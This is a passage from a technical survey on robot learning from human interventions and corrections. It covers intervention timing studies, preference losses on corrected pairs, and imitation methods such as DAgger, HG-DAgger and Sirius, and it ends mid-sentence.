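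The robot is given neither the true values nor what the person expects. Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore assume that the person chooses their own actions in a noisily rational way. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between their log probabilities, so a policy network can replace Q. A second network estimates what the person expects the robot to do. The two networks train together to predict, at every moment, whether the person intervened, and the policy also learns to imitate the person's actions during takeovers. Moments without intervention contain no human action to imitate, but they still change the policy through the prediction training.

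In a test with one person, a real robot arm had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. With MILE, it succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of three attempts each, while other imitation methods barely improved. MILE also came first or tied for first on four simulated tasks, but the simulated people in those tasks decided when to intervene using MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage.

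A study with ten participants was a better test of the formula. They intervened about 30–40% of the time, and MILE predicted the timing of their interventions more accurately than a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a baseline that always predicted no intervention.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge two limits of their model. It uses only the current state, although a person may wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking over. They also assume that people predict the robot's behaviour accurately. Someone who trusts the robot too much will stay silent before a failure, and the learner will wrongly count this silence as evidence that the robot's actions were good.

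### Waiting to see whether the robot recovers

More recent data suggest that people do wait. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks for about 200,000 steps in total. It judged the robot's behaviour using value estimates from a separate reference policy trained for each task. The robot's action was about as close in value to the best available action when people intervened as when they did not. However, people tended to take over after the value of the robot's state had stopped rising or begun to fall.

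Teegavarapu and colleagues turn this finding into a simple rule. A simulated person intervenes with one probability when

V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ

and with another probability otherwise. V(s) measures how promising a state is, k is the number of steps the person looks back, and δ is the least progress they will accept. To test the rule, the researchers ranked six learning algorithms by how well they did with real people and again with simulated ones. The progress rule reproduced the real ranking exactly, and a rule based on the quality of single actions matched it less well. This is encouraging, but the comparison covered only six algorithms, and the researchers chose k and δ to fit human data.

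The result contradicts the assumption that people step in as soon as the robot does something bad. It is also evidence against MILE's reliance on the current state. It is still consistent with the idea that expectations matter, because someone who has watched a robot stall has good reason to expect little from its next action. Supervisors in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) described their decisions in similar terms. Novices looked for clear signs, such as a robot that had stopped, and one experienced participant gave the robot time to explore before stepping in.

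The steps before a takeover are harder to label when the person waits to intervene. If a robot goes wrong ten seconds before the person intervenes and the learner labels only the last two seconds as bad, it will treat the other eight seconds of failure as approved behaviour. A ten-second window would fix this case, but it would label good behaviour as bad whenever the person reacted quickly. The same trade-off applies to methods that build preference pairs from behaviour before an intervention.

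*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) gives the example of an expert who steps in just before a robot hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid crashing into trees, but the expert may have objected to its course much earlier. The paper observes that experts generally know afterwards how late they were, so a learner could use their estimates to set how far back the objection applies. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) allows for reaction time by counting states as bad from shortly before a takeover until shortly before the driver hands back control.

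People also hold back on purpose. *Teaching is a Process* lists "withholding" as a teaching decision, which people use to encourage a robot's independence or to test what it has learned. A teacher's silence during such a test does not mean approval of what the robot is doing.

### People treat good and poor robots differently

The person's standard may also change with the robot's past performance. The most detailed evidence comes from *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, a 2025 study in which 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 trials. The arm had to place coloured shapes in holes of the same colour, and participants could push it towards the right hole whenever they chose. Half of them supervised a poor robot, which would have succeeded without help in 25% of trials, and the rest supervised a good robot, which would have succeeded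 in 75%. In half of the planned failures, the robot headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it missed the holes completely.

The researchers also varied how clearly the arm's motion revealed its goal. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated the path so that an observer could guess the goal early, and illegible motion started towards the wrong goals. The two levels of competence and three kinds of motion made six groups of ten people each. The robot followed a fixed script and everyone received the maximum payment, but participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often.

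When the robot's motion was predictable or legible, people corrected the good robot earlier than the poor one. The researchers had expected people to trust the good robot and therefore correct it later. With predictable motion, people corrected the good robot with an average of 14% of its path left, and the poor robot with 5% left. With legible motion, the averages were 16% and 4%. The researchers suggest that people expect a lot from a good robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. They recommend that algorithms learning from a poor robot give less weight to its behaviour before a correction and more to the correction itself.

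The researchers had also predicted that people would overlook more of the good robot's failures and make more unnecessary corrections to the poor one. The reported results were again the opposite. People failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's planned failures and 2.8% of the good robot's (p < 0.0001). They corrected 2.0% of the poor robot's planned successes and 9.8% of the good robot's (p = 0.017). The kind of motion did not significantly affect either rate. People missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second.

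The researchers also tested whether people trade precision against effort, an assumption behind the effort penalty in many models of physical corrections. They measured effort from the torque people applied, and precision from how close the gripper's position and angle were to the target after the first correction. Greater effort went with greater precision in all six groups, but only weakly. The correlations were about 0.18 for the poor robot with predictable or illegible motion, and below 0.07 in the other four groups. The researchers take this as support for the trade-off, but correlations below 0.07 are too small to distinguish from zero with these sample sizes. They also report a significantly weaker correlation for the poor robot when its motion was legible than when it was predictable (p = 0.0075). That p-value is unadjusted, and the difference would not be significant after a standard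 correction for all eleven comparisons they list.

The researchers note that their groups of ten people were small. They also analysed timing and effort as if all trials were independent. Trials by the same person are likely to be similar, so this can make differences look more certain than they are.

### How often silence hides a failure

To interpret silence, a learner needs to know how often the robot fails as well as how often people miss failures. Let f be the share of trials in which the robot would fail without help, m the share of those failures that people miss, and u the share of successes that they correct unnecessarily. Then

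P(failure | no correction) = m·f / (m·f + (1 − u)(1 − f))

For the poor robot, f is 0.75, m is 0.113 and u is 0.020, so about 26% of uncorrected trials were failures. For the good robot, f is 0.25, m is 0.028 and u is 0.098, so about 1% were.

The paper reports very different numbers for this quantity, which it calls the false omission rate.

| Share of uncorrected trials that were failures | Poor robot | Good robot |
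|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the reported missed and unnecessary corrections | 26% | 1% |
| Reported in the paper | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| If the paper exchanged the labels of its rates | 11% | 3% |

The reported rates are inconsistent with each other. The paper averages each rate over participants, but averaging can shift the result only a little and cannot explain the gap for the poor robot. Each participant saw 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes. If they missed 11.3% of the failures on average, their average false omission rate must be above 8%, however the misses were spread among them. The reported rates also conflict with the paper's correction counts. They imply about 1,287 corrections of the poor robot and 608 of the good one, but the paper's table of correlations lists 1,411 and 539.

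One possible explanation is that the paper swapped some labels. The false omission rates would then be 11.3% and 2.8%, and the shares of failures that people missed would be 4.1% and 7.1%. The figures of 2.0% and 9.8% would be the shares of corrections that were unnecessary, rather than the shares of successes that people corrected. With the labels swapped, the figures imply about 1,409 corrections for the poor robot, almost exactly the number listed, but about 495 for the good robot, compared with 539 listed. Nothing in the paper confirms a swap. If there was one, people missed a larger share of the good robot's failures, as the researchers had predicted.

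The discrepancy matters because the researchers advise that learning algorithms treat silence as endorsement more cautiously when the robot is highly competent. This advice follows from the reported false omission rates, but both of the other calculations suggest the opposite. Even in the reported figures, the difference between the robots lost significance when the researchers excluded the first four trials (p = 0.054), and it shrank further when they excluded the first eight (p = 0.51).

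Trusting silence less is safer when the robot often fails, mainly because there are more failures to miss. Suppose an evaluator misses 5% of failures with both a poor robot and a good one, and never corrects a success. About 13% of the poor robot's uncorrected trials would be failures, compared with under 2% of the good robot's.

For an algorithm that labels uncorrected behaviour as good enough, the labels are least reliable early in training, when the robot fails most. Expert Intervention Learning keeps data from every round, so those early labelling mistakes stay in the training set. Later in training, interventions become the less reliable signal. Depending on how one reads the paper's figures, either 23% or 10% of corrections to the good robot interrupted a trial that would have succeeded, compared with 1% or 2% for the poor robot. The researchers consider unnecessary corrections less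 harmful than missed ones, because the correction still shows the robot how to do the task. That is true for a learner that only imitates the correction, but one that also labels the preceding steps as bad will learn to avoid behaviour that was fine.

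## Turning corrected examples into reward-model training data

A correction produces two versions of the same piece of behaviour, one from the robot and one from the person. A learner can treat the person's version as the preferred one and train a reward model on many such comparisons. If the reward model is a neural network, it doesn't need a predefined list of features. How well this works depends on which two pieces of behaviour the learner compares and on whether the person's change was an improvement.

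### From a correction to a loss

The learner first stores the context, the original behaviour and the correction. In the cup example, the context includes the positions of the laptop, the table and the goal. Without these positions, the network would receive two paths but no information that explains why the longer one is better.

Next, the learner aligns the two versions so that they cover the same part of the task. If the person changed two seconds of a ten-second path, the other eight seconds tell the learner nothing about the correction. The learner then labels the corrected version as the better one, which gives a corrected pair, and adjusts the network to reduce the loss

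L = −log σ(r_corrected − r_original)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Each r is the network's score for one version, usually the sum of its rewards for the individual steps. The sigmoid of the difference is the probability that the person prefers the corrected version, as in the Bradley–Terry model with β set to 1.

Suppose the network scores the path around the laptop at 1.2 and the path over it at 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so the probability is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Training raises the first score and lowers the second, with a strength of 1 − 0.62, or 0.38. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.97 and the strength 0.62. If the network already scored the corrected path 3 units higher, the strength would be only 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the network still gets wrong.

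The loss ignores the size of the correction: a nudge of one centimetre and a complete change of route each produce one label.

### What to compare with the correction

The obvious behaviour to label as worse is what the robot would have done without the correction. If the robot had a plan, that is the unexecuted rest of the plan. It starts from the same state as the correction, so a difference in score must come from the behaviour that follows. In simulation, researchers can match the starting states without a plan. Metz and colleagues reset the simulator to the start of a recorded segment and let an expert policy act from there.

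The learner could instead use the robot's behaviour from before the person stepped in, which is always recorded. But that behaviour started from a different state, often a better one. If the arm carried the cup safely for five seconds before drifting towards the laptop, those five seconds may deserve a higher score than a correction that begins with the cup already over the keyboard.

Differences in length can also distort the comparison. Suppose an untrained network gives every step a reward of 0.1. A detour of 60 steps then scores 6 and a straight path of 40 steps scores 4, so the network assigns an 88% probability to the detour being preferred, only because it is longer. Wang and Fitzgerald avoid this by averaging the rewards over the steps instead of summing them, but an average does not penalise a path for being slow.

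A learner can also compare the original and corrected paths point by point. Wang and Fitzgerald resample both paths to 30 points, each a fixed fraction of the way through, and label every corrected point as better than its counterpart. One correction then gives 30 labels instead of one, and they show where the two paths differ. However, points at the same fraction of each path may belong to different stages of the task. If a takeover begins by undoing progress, as with the rehung shirt, the labels for the early points will be wrong.

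Mehta and Losey add more comparisons in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They generate variations of the correction itself and label those as worse too. Each variation is

ξ̂ = ξ + Mλ

where ξ is the corrected path, λ is random noise and M is a matrix that smooths the noise, so that the path bends gently instead of jittering. Writing ξ_r for the robot's original segment, ξ_c for the correction and ξ̂_c for a variation of it, the loss for one correction is

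L = −log σ(R(ξ_c) − R(ξ_r)) − E[log σ(R(ξ_c) − R(ξ̂_c))]

where R is the network's total score for a path and E is an average over the variations. The first term is the ordinary loss for a corrected pair. The second gets more information out of each correction, but only by assuming that the person chose the best path in the neighbourhood. If the person moved the cup one centimetre clear of the laptop but would have liked ten, the learner will wrongly label variations that take it a little further away as worse.

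### Learning a reward model from scratch

Mehta and Losey trained three networks on the same feedback and averaged their scores. They retrained the networks after each input from the person, then searched for the highest-scoring path to the goal. This way, the robot did not have to learn by trial and error next to a person.

In one experiment, 15 simulated people each gave six inputs to teach a robot arm to carry coffee either close to the table or around a laptop. Mehta and Losey measured regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible path. Corrections alone gave lower regret than demonstrations or comparisons alone, and an even mix of all three gave the lowest. They suggest that corrections did well because the robot updated its reward model after each one, whereas the simulated person gave all the demonstrations before the first update. The advantage may therefore come from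 the timing of the feedback rather than its type.

Another simulation tested the benefit of doing without predefined features. Ten simulated people each gave one demonstration and 19 corrections, and the researchers supplied varying numbers of the relevant features. The baselines were coactive learning, which adjusts weights on known features, and Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which first learns missing features from extra examples.

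| Features supplied to the robot | Regret with the neural reward model, after 20 inputs |
|---|---|
| All | Similar to both baselines when the task was to stay near the table; higher than FERL's when avoiding a laptop; higher than both when keeping a cup upright |
| All but one | Lower than both baselines for the laptop and the cup; lower than FERL's only for the table |
| None | Lower than both baselines on all three tasks |

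A good list of features is useful because the network doesn't have to learn them. But if the list is incomplete, the network does better without it, even though it starts with less information.

Mehta and Losey also ran a study in which 15 people taught a real robot arm one of three tasks using each of four learning methods. With Mehta and Losey's method, participants gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. This method produced significantly lower regret than two of the others on every task, but significantly lower regret than plain imitation on only one. Participants rated it the best learner, but did not find giving it feedback significantly easier. Since nobody taught the robot with corrections alone, the study does not show how much the corrections contributed.

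With two of the methods in the study, participants could either demonstrate the whole task again or correct part of the robot's attempt. After two demonstrations, the robot was still so far from the intended behaviour that participants kept giving full demonstrations. People may find corrections worthwhile only when the robot's behaviour is already roughly right.

### Corrections compared with other training data

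Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback on a larger scale, using the simulated experts described earlier. Besides corrections, they used demonstrations, comparisons, ratings from 1 to 10, and two kinds of description, one scoring groups of similar states and actions and the other comparing such groups. Six of the ten tasks required a simulated body to move efficiently, one involved a robot arm, and three involved a car in traffic. For each kind of feedback, they trained reward models on 10,000 items, most of them segments of up to 50 steps, and then trained new policies to maximise the learned rewards. They repeated this with five separate datasets.

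Corrections and demonstrations used the same expert behaviour as the better half of each pair and differed only in the worse half. A correction was paired with the segment the expert had improved on, and a demonstration was paired with random behaviour, which had worked better in the researchers' trials than other imperfect attempts. So a close match between the two halves of a pair is not always an advantage.

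Descriptions usually gave the best results, but demonstrations did best at swimming. Some of the policies matched the experts on three tasks, but the policies fell well short on others, including swimming and four-legged walking.

On the six movement tasks, the rewards learned from corrections and demonstrations correlated less with the true reward than those learned from other feedback. Metz and colleagues attribute this to having calculated ratings and comparisons directly from the true reward, whereas a correction only showed that an expert had done better than a learner. A network can fit pairs of expert and learner behaviour partly by recognising how the expert moves. Even so, some policies for a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance when trained with rewards that correlated weakly with the true one.

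Surprisingly, random errors in the labels sometimes improved the policies, particularly those trained from corrections. The researchers introduced the errors by slightly changing the true rewards before labelling the pairs, which mostly reversed the labels of pairs that were similar in quality. They argue that the errors stopped the network from fitting tiny differences too closely, so it relied more on pairs with an obvious winner.

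Averaging the rewards from all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind on a task with a running two-legged "cheetah", but did no better than a typical single kind on a two-legged walking task. When Metz and colleagues tried smaller combinations in an earlier trial on the cheetah, every pair that left out corrections did better than either kind alone, and combinations of three also did much better without corrections.

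This seems to conflict with Mehta and Losey's finding that a mix including corrections works best. But the earlier trial was a weak test, with one task, four runs and feedback on single steps instead of whole segments. The methods also differ. Mehta and Losey trained the same networks on all the feedback together, while Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind and averaged the outputs, so one poor model could make the average worse.

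### Pairs from before and after an intervention

Unlike these two projects, Wang and Fitzgerald (November 2026) used the timing of corrections. They built pairs from behaviour before and after each intervention, using 876 corrections people gave a real robot arm in pick-and-place trials. They attribute the data to the 2025 study of robot competence and legible motion but report 120 participants, whereas that study reported 60. They kept only corrections from the first 90% of the robot's path so that there was enough behaviour before and after each one to compare.

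For behaviour after the intervention, they tried both whole trajectories and the 30 matched points. For behaviour before it, they tested two ideas about how a person's opinion of the robot changes:

- **Decreasing:** the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse in the person's eyes, so each moment is better than the next.
- **Peak and drop:** the behaviour improves up to some moment and then gets worse until the person steps in. The peak is unknown, so the algorithm alternates between estimating where it was and refitting the network.

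The network's inputs were seven measures of motion, such as smoothness, distance to the goal and how clearly the motion revealed the goal. It therefore depended on features the researchers had chosen, unlike Mehta and Losey's reward model. The loss used the cumulative normal distribution, as MILE does, instead of the sigmoid.

Nobody can observe what the participants valued, so Wang and Fitzgerald tested the learned values indirectly. In the first test, they used the network to infer where the person wanted the object to go. Possible goals were spaced one centimetre apart on a 40-by-60-centimetre area, and those that best explained the correction received more probability. They compared the result with a target distribution centred on the true goal, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the second test, they used another network to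 predict how many seconds remained before the person would intervene, given up to ten seconds of the learned values.

The table gives averages from the runs in which they chose the model settings. Lower is better in both columns.

| Pairs used for training | KL divergence when inferring the goal | Error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole trajectories | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| After: matched timesteps | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
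| Before: decreasing | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before: peak and drop | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The target distribution had a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, so divergences of 0.703 and 0.073 would correspond to errors of about 3.6 and 1.1 centimetres if the network's only mistake were to shift the whole distribution. Whole-trajectory pairs also gave much less consistent results. Averaging a path into a single score hides where it differs from the original, and when the arm mostly needs to head somewhere else, nearly every matched point is informative. The nonlinear network also mattered, since a weighted sum of the same seven measures gave a divergence of 1.574 even with matched timesteps.

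Pairs from before the intervention were better for predicting when it would come. The steadily decreasing version did better than peak and drop, which is odd because there is evidence that people often step in after a robot's progress has stalled, and a robot that makes good progress and then stalls should fit peak and drop. But peak and drop also requires the algorithm to find the peak, and mistakes there would make the labels wrong, so the result does not show that people's opinions fall from the first moment.

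Wang and Fitzgerald then combined the best version from each side, matched timesteps and steadily decreasing values, by training two networks and using both outputs. The combination had the lowest average divergence for the goal and was close to the best at predicting interventions. It was not significantly better than matched timesteps alone on the goal test or decreasing values alone on the intervention test, but it lets one system do both jobs. On both tests, it did significantly better than a version of MILE (the model based on what people expect the robot to do) that they had adapted to learn values.

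To check whether the predictions depended on the order of events, the researchers shuffled the values. This increased the error for every method except matched timesteps, which had learned nothing from the behaviour before an intervention.

They also tested the networks on people whose corrections had not appeared in training. Most results barely changed, but the adapted MILE became significantly worse at inferring goals, and matched timesteps became worse at predicting interventions. This is encouraging for robots that will work with new users, although all the participants had supervised the same arm doing the same kind of task.

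The goal-inference scores warrant some caution because the training used the true goals. The network learned to rank one piece of behaviour above another, but it also learned to minimise the divergence from the target distribution, the same quantity that the test measured. The scores therefore show that corrections can help locate a goal once a network has trained on examples with known goals, but not that corrected pairs alone would have produced equally good values. The prediction test also gave the network the true goal, which a robot would normally have to infer first.

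Wang and Fitzgerald also did not train a robot to maximise the learned values. Recent work on other reward models suggests that doing so could change the ranking of the methods. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) trained reward models on examples of failure and used them to improve a real robot's policy. They found that scores on recorded behaviour only loosely predicted how well the robot would learn. One reward model, before they adapted it to their tasks, gave about half the maximum score for stacking cups before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. Training with it reduced the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%.

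### When the label is misleading

Labelling the corrected version as better is safer than treating it as ideal. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, make this point about user edits to text written by a language model. A user may fix the worst sentence and leave the rest, so a model that imitates the edited text will copy the remaining faults. A learner that only ranks the edited text above the original avoids treating those faults as correct.

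Misra and colleagues also work out when such pairs fit the Bradley–Terry model. Let y be the original, y′ the edited version and x the context. Let q be the probability that a user makes a particular edit, and π* the probability that the best policy would produce a particular output. Here the best policy is the one that keeps users' editing low without moving too far from the model they started with. The condition is

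q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

If the best policy would produce version B three times as often as version A, users must be three times as likely to change A into B as to change B into A. Users can still make occasional mistakes, as long as they make fewer when the difference in quality is larger.

Even when the condition holds, the learner learns what people tend to change, which may differ from what they want. Someone who habitually pulls every path towards their own body will teach the robot that closer paths are better. Mehta and Losey describe a teacher who cannot reach the far side of a table and so always stops the arm short of the goal. More corrections from the same person would repeat the error. They suggest checking the corrections against another kind of feedback, since the teacher could still watch two complete paths and say which is better.

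Corrected pairs also cover only a small part of what a robot might do. Both versions usually lie close to the robot's original behaviour, so the network's scores for other behaviour are guesses. Metz and colleagues note that their learned rewards are well defined only for trajectories like those in the training data, and they did not expect the resulting policies to surpass the experts easily. The problem is worse when a planner searches for the highest-scoring path, since it may find one that scores well only because nobody has corrected anything like it. Asking for new corrections after each update helps because people can then correct the new mistakes.

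Within the covered region, a network can fit the pairs for the wrong reason. In Ngui and colleagues' test with a harmless cup next to the laptop, the networks that learned from the arm's motion avoided the place where the two objects had stood instead of the laptop. More paths in the same scene could not have revealed the error, because avoiding either the place or the laptop would have given the same labels.

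The network may also learn to recognise human intervention instead of quality. A hand-guided arm tends to move differently from one that follows its own controller, perhaps more slowly or less smoothly, and a camera may show the person's hand. If every preferred example has these signs and no rejected example does, the network can reduce its loss by rewarding those signs. A policy trained on that reward might learn to move slowly or jerkily.

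Developers of language models face a similar problem. They can likewise pair a response with its edited version, using the user's request as the context, and train either a reward model or the language model itself on the pair. Misra and colleagues point out that in ordinary preference data the model writes both responses, whereas in an edited pair a person has changed one of them. Any consistent trace of editing can therefore help a model predict which response is labeled as preferred.

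Companies nevertheless use human edits to train large models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes preference data for Meta's image-and-text models in which annotators chose the better of two responses and could then correct its factual mistakes. For ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL, which also handles images and text, annotators ranked several responses and then improved one that needed little editing. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), these edits added variety that the model's own responses lacked.

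Both reports also discuss artificial pairs, in which a language model inserts errors into a good response to make a worse one. Meta used such pairs, but the Seed1.5-VL team avoided them, citing several studies in which reward models learned patterns that distinguished edited responses from originals and then failed to generalise. Instead, the team generated many responses to questions with known answers and ranked the correct ones higher. Because a model wrote all of these responses, the reward model could not use signs of editing to identify the better one. The edited responses in the cited studies were the worse ones, but a reward model could learn the same shortcut when the edited response is better.

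Some robotics methods offer partial protection, though their designers used them for other reasons. Mehta and Losey's variations start from the person's movement, so most traces of the hand appear in both the preferred and the rejected path. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues had an operator guide the arm through a movement once, then put the objects back and filmed the robot repeating the movement by itself. Replaying corrections this way would keep the person's hands out of the video, but it would require resetting the scene and running the movement a second time.

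## Training a policy to imitate takeovers

A robot can also learn from takeovers without a reward model, by training its policy to do what the operator did. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which adjusts the policy to reduce the loss

L = ‖π(s) − a‖²

where s is a recorded state, a is the person's action in that state, and π(s) is the action the policy would take. The loss is the same for demonstrations and takeovers, but the states differ. Takeovers record what a person does once the robot has started to go wrong, which clean demonstrations rarely include.

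### How small errors compound

Suppose a policy trained on perfect deliveries lets the cup drift two centimetres off the usual path. No demonstration passed through that position, so the policy's next action is likely to be worse, and the cup moves even further from the training data. A person would steer back, but good demonstrators rarely drift, so the policy has no examples of steering back.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get. Let a task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action in states the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost, π the policy and π* the expert, then

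J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

One factor of T is the number of steps at which a first mistake can happen, and the other is the number of steps a mistake can spoil. A robot that acts 20 times a second takes 600 steps in a 30-second task. With ε at 0.0005, it would complete most such tasks without a mistake, yet the bound allows an added cost of 180 steps. For a task twice as long, the bound is four times as high, at 720. This is a worst case, but the added cost does grow this way in some tasks.

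Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the states it visits.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier data, retrain the policy, and return to step 2.

Some versions also let the expert's action replace the policy's at random steps, less often in each round. In every version, the policy's own mistakes determine which states the expert labels. The bound becomes

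J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + c

where c is a constant and ε is now the error on the states that the learner visited during training. The new quantity, u, is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert controls the robot from then on. With u at 5 and ε still at 0.0005, the middle term is 1.5 steps for the 30-second task and 3 steps for one twice as long.

This improvement requires an expert who can recover quickly from a mistake. If a shirt slips off a hanger, u is a few seconds' work, but if an egg breaks, u can be as large as the rest of the task, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. The improvement also requires that some policy can match the expert closely on all the collected states, which are more varied than those in the demonstrations. The proof needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and a strongly convex loss, a condition that neural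 networks generally do not meet. Even then, it guarantees only that one of the policies from the successive rounds is good, and that policy may not be the last one.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which a person supplied the steering. Extra laps of ordinary demonstrations did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because most of the laps looked alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the policy trained on demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so it had never shown how to clear one when standing right next to it.

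### Labelling actions without being in control

DAgger needs the expert's action for every state the robot visits, which is easy for a planning program to provide but difficult for a person. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) points out that a 30-second task at 20 actions a second would need 600 labels for every attempt, each one an exact movement of the arm.

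The person could instead operate the controls while the policy drives, but *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why this also works poorly. People steer by watching how a vehicle responds and adjusting. If the policy has control, turning the wheel has no effect, and the person may turn it further than they would in a responsive car. If control switches at random between the person and the policy, the steering feels delayed. Kelly and colleagues compare this to pilots who overcorrect an aircraft and make it oscillate. The person may then record actions they would never take when driving normally.

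In human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, a person watches the policy drive a vehicle and takes over when it enters a state they consider unsafe. They keep full control until they have returned the vehicle to safety, and only their actions during the takeover are added to the training data. In other variants, such as *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), the robot determines when the person takes over.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles. All the policies started from the same 10,000 expert actions and then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose performance became unstable in later rounds as the policy gained more control. The researchers suspect that the steering began to feel delayed, which made the labels worse. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger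 policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the policy trained on demonstrations alone had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers caution that these road tests were too short to be statistically reliable.

DAgger's guarantee assumes labels for all the states the learner visits, but human gating leaves HG-DAgger without labels for the states before a takeover. HG-DAgger also relies on a person who can spot danger and react in time.

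### How much a takeover should count

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did by itself, even what it did well. According to Mandlekar and colleagues, a policy retrained without this data can behave very differently from the previous one and make new mistakes that nobody has corrected. Including the robot's own actions in the training data keeps the new policy closer to the old one, so it is more likely to reach the states where people have demonstrated what to do by taking over. But the robot controls most of the steps, so its actions would outweigh the takeovers if every step counted equally in training.

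Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression, draws half of each training batch from takeovers and half from the rest of the data. They argue for this weighting because takeovers cluster around bottlenecks, such as fitting a coffee pod into its holder, where only a precise sequence of actions works.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, present a system called Sirius that also uses the timing of takeovers. Like Expert Intervention Learning, it treats the robot's last actions before a takeover as bad, but it simply ignores them instead of training the policy to avoid them. It ignores the last 15 actions, or about two seconds, which was their operator's average reaction time. If P(c) is the share of the data in category c and P*(c) is the share it should have in training, each example gets the weight

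w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

Sirius sets P* to one half for takeovers and zero for the moments before them. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other behaviour makes up the remainder. The table shows the weights each method would give to an invented dataset.

| Kind of data | Share of the data | HG-DAgger | Intervention Weighted Regression | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10% | 3.3 | 5 | 5 |
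| Demonstrations | 20% | 3.3 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Robot, just before a takeover | 10% | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Robot, at other times | 60% | 0 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

The choice of weights strongly affects the result. Mandlekar and colleagues compared methods on two simulated tasks using the same amount of human control for each. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022) had 12 people train simulated robots on four tasks, including closing a microwave and unplugging a charger.

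| Success rate | Full demonstrations | HG-DAgger | Intervention Weighted Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threading a rod through a ring, one operator | 76.7% | 75.3% | 87.3% |
| Loading a coffee machine, three operators | 64.9% | 69.6% | 87.5% |
| Average of Chisari and colleagues' four tasks | 75% | 73% | 85% |

In Chisari and colleagues' study, HG-DAgger did about as well as a policy trained on full demonstrations, so takeovers are not always better training data. However, the demonstration policy learned from 100 full demonstrations, while HG-DAgger and the other methods started with 10 and then used corrections on about a fifth of the robot's steps.

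Intervention Weighted Regression did better mostly because of how it used the data. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied it to the takeovers they had collected for HG-DAgger, the resulting policies succeeded 87.3% of the time at threading and 85.6% at loading the coffee machine. Collecting all the takeovers in one round instead of three made no significant difference to threading, but it lowered success on the longer coffee task by about 7%, perhaps because a single policy does not make enough different mistakes.

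Liu and colleagues found that training worked best when takeovers got half the total weight in training. A lower weight made poor use of the corrections, while a higher one left too little variety in what the policy learned from. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods, although one operator supplied all the takeovers for each task. They could also delete most of the stored data without hurting performance if they started with the runs that had the fewest takeovers. In a nut-assembly task, 15% of the data was enough.

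These weights make sense only if the operator's actions are worth copying. Chisari and colleagues let people press a button to mark bad behaviour that they could not easily correct, and then left the marked steps out of training. With this option, the average success rate on their four tasks rose from 85% to 92%.

### Recover, correct, then end the episode

RaC changes what operators do during a takeover but keeps the training loss the same. Operators must recover before they correct, and Hu and colleagues add a second rule that the episode ends as soon as the takeover is over, even if later steps remain.

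To help operators follow the first rule, the researchers overlay a heatmap on the camera view that shows where the grippers were most often during the demonstrations. If the robot fails to scoop up a burger with a spatula, for example, the operator moves the arm back to a bright area of the map and tries again from there.

The second rule focuses data collection on the states that matter most. After a takeover, the robot begins the next step from a position that a person prepared, which may differ from the positions it reaches by itself, so it would learn less about its own mistakes from data collected after that point. Ending early also puts more of the data budget into the early steps, which have to succeed before the later ones can begin.

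The training data consist of full demonstrations, takeovers, and runs that the robot completed without help. The learner discards the robot's own actions from any run with a takeover, as HG-DAgger does. The policy, a neural network with 368 million parameters, predicts one second of motion at a time and carries out the first half before predicting again.

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on a real two-armed robot with three long tasks:

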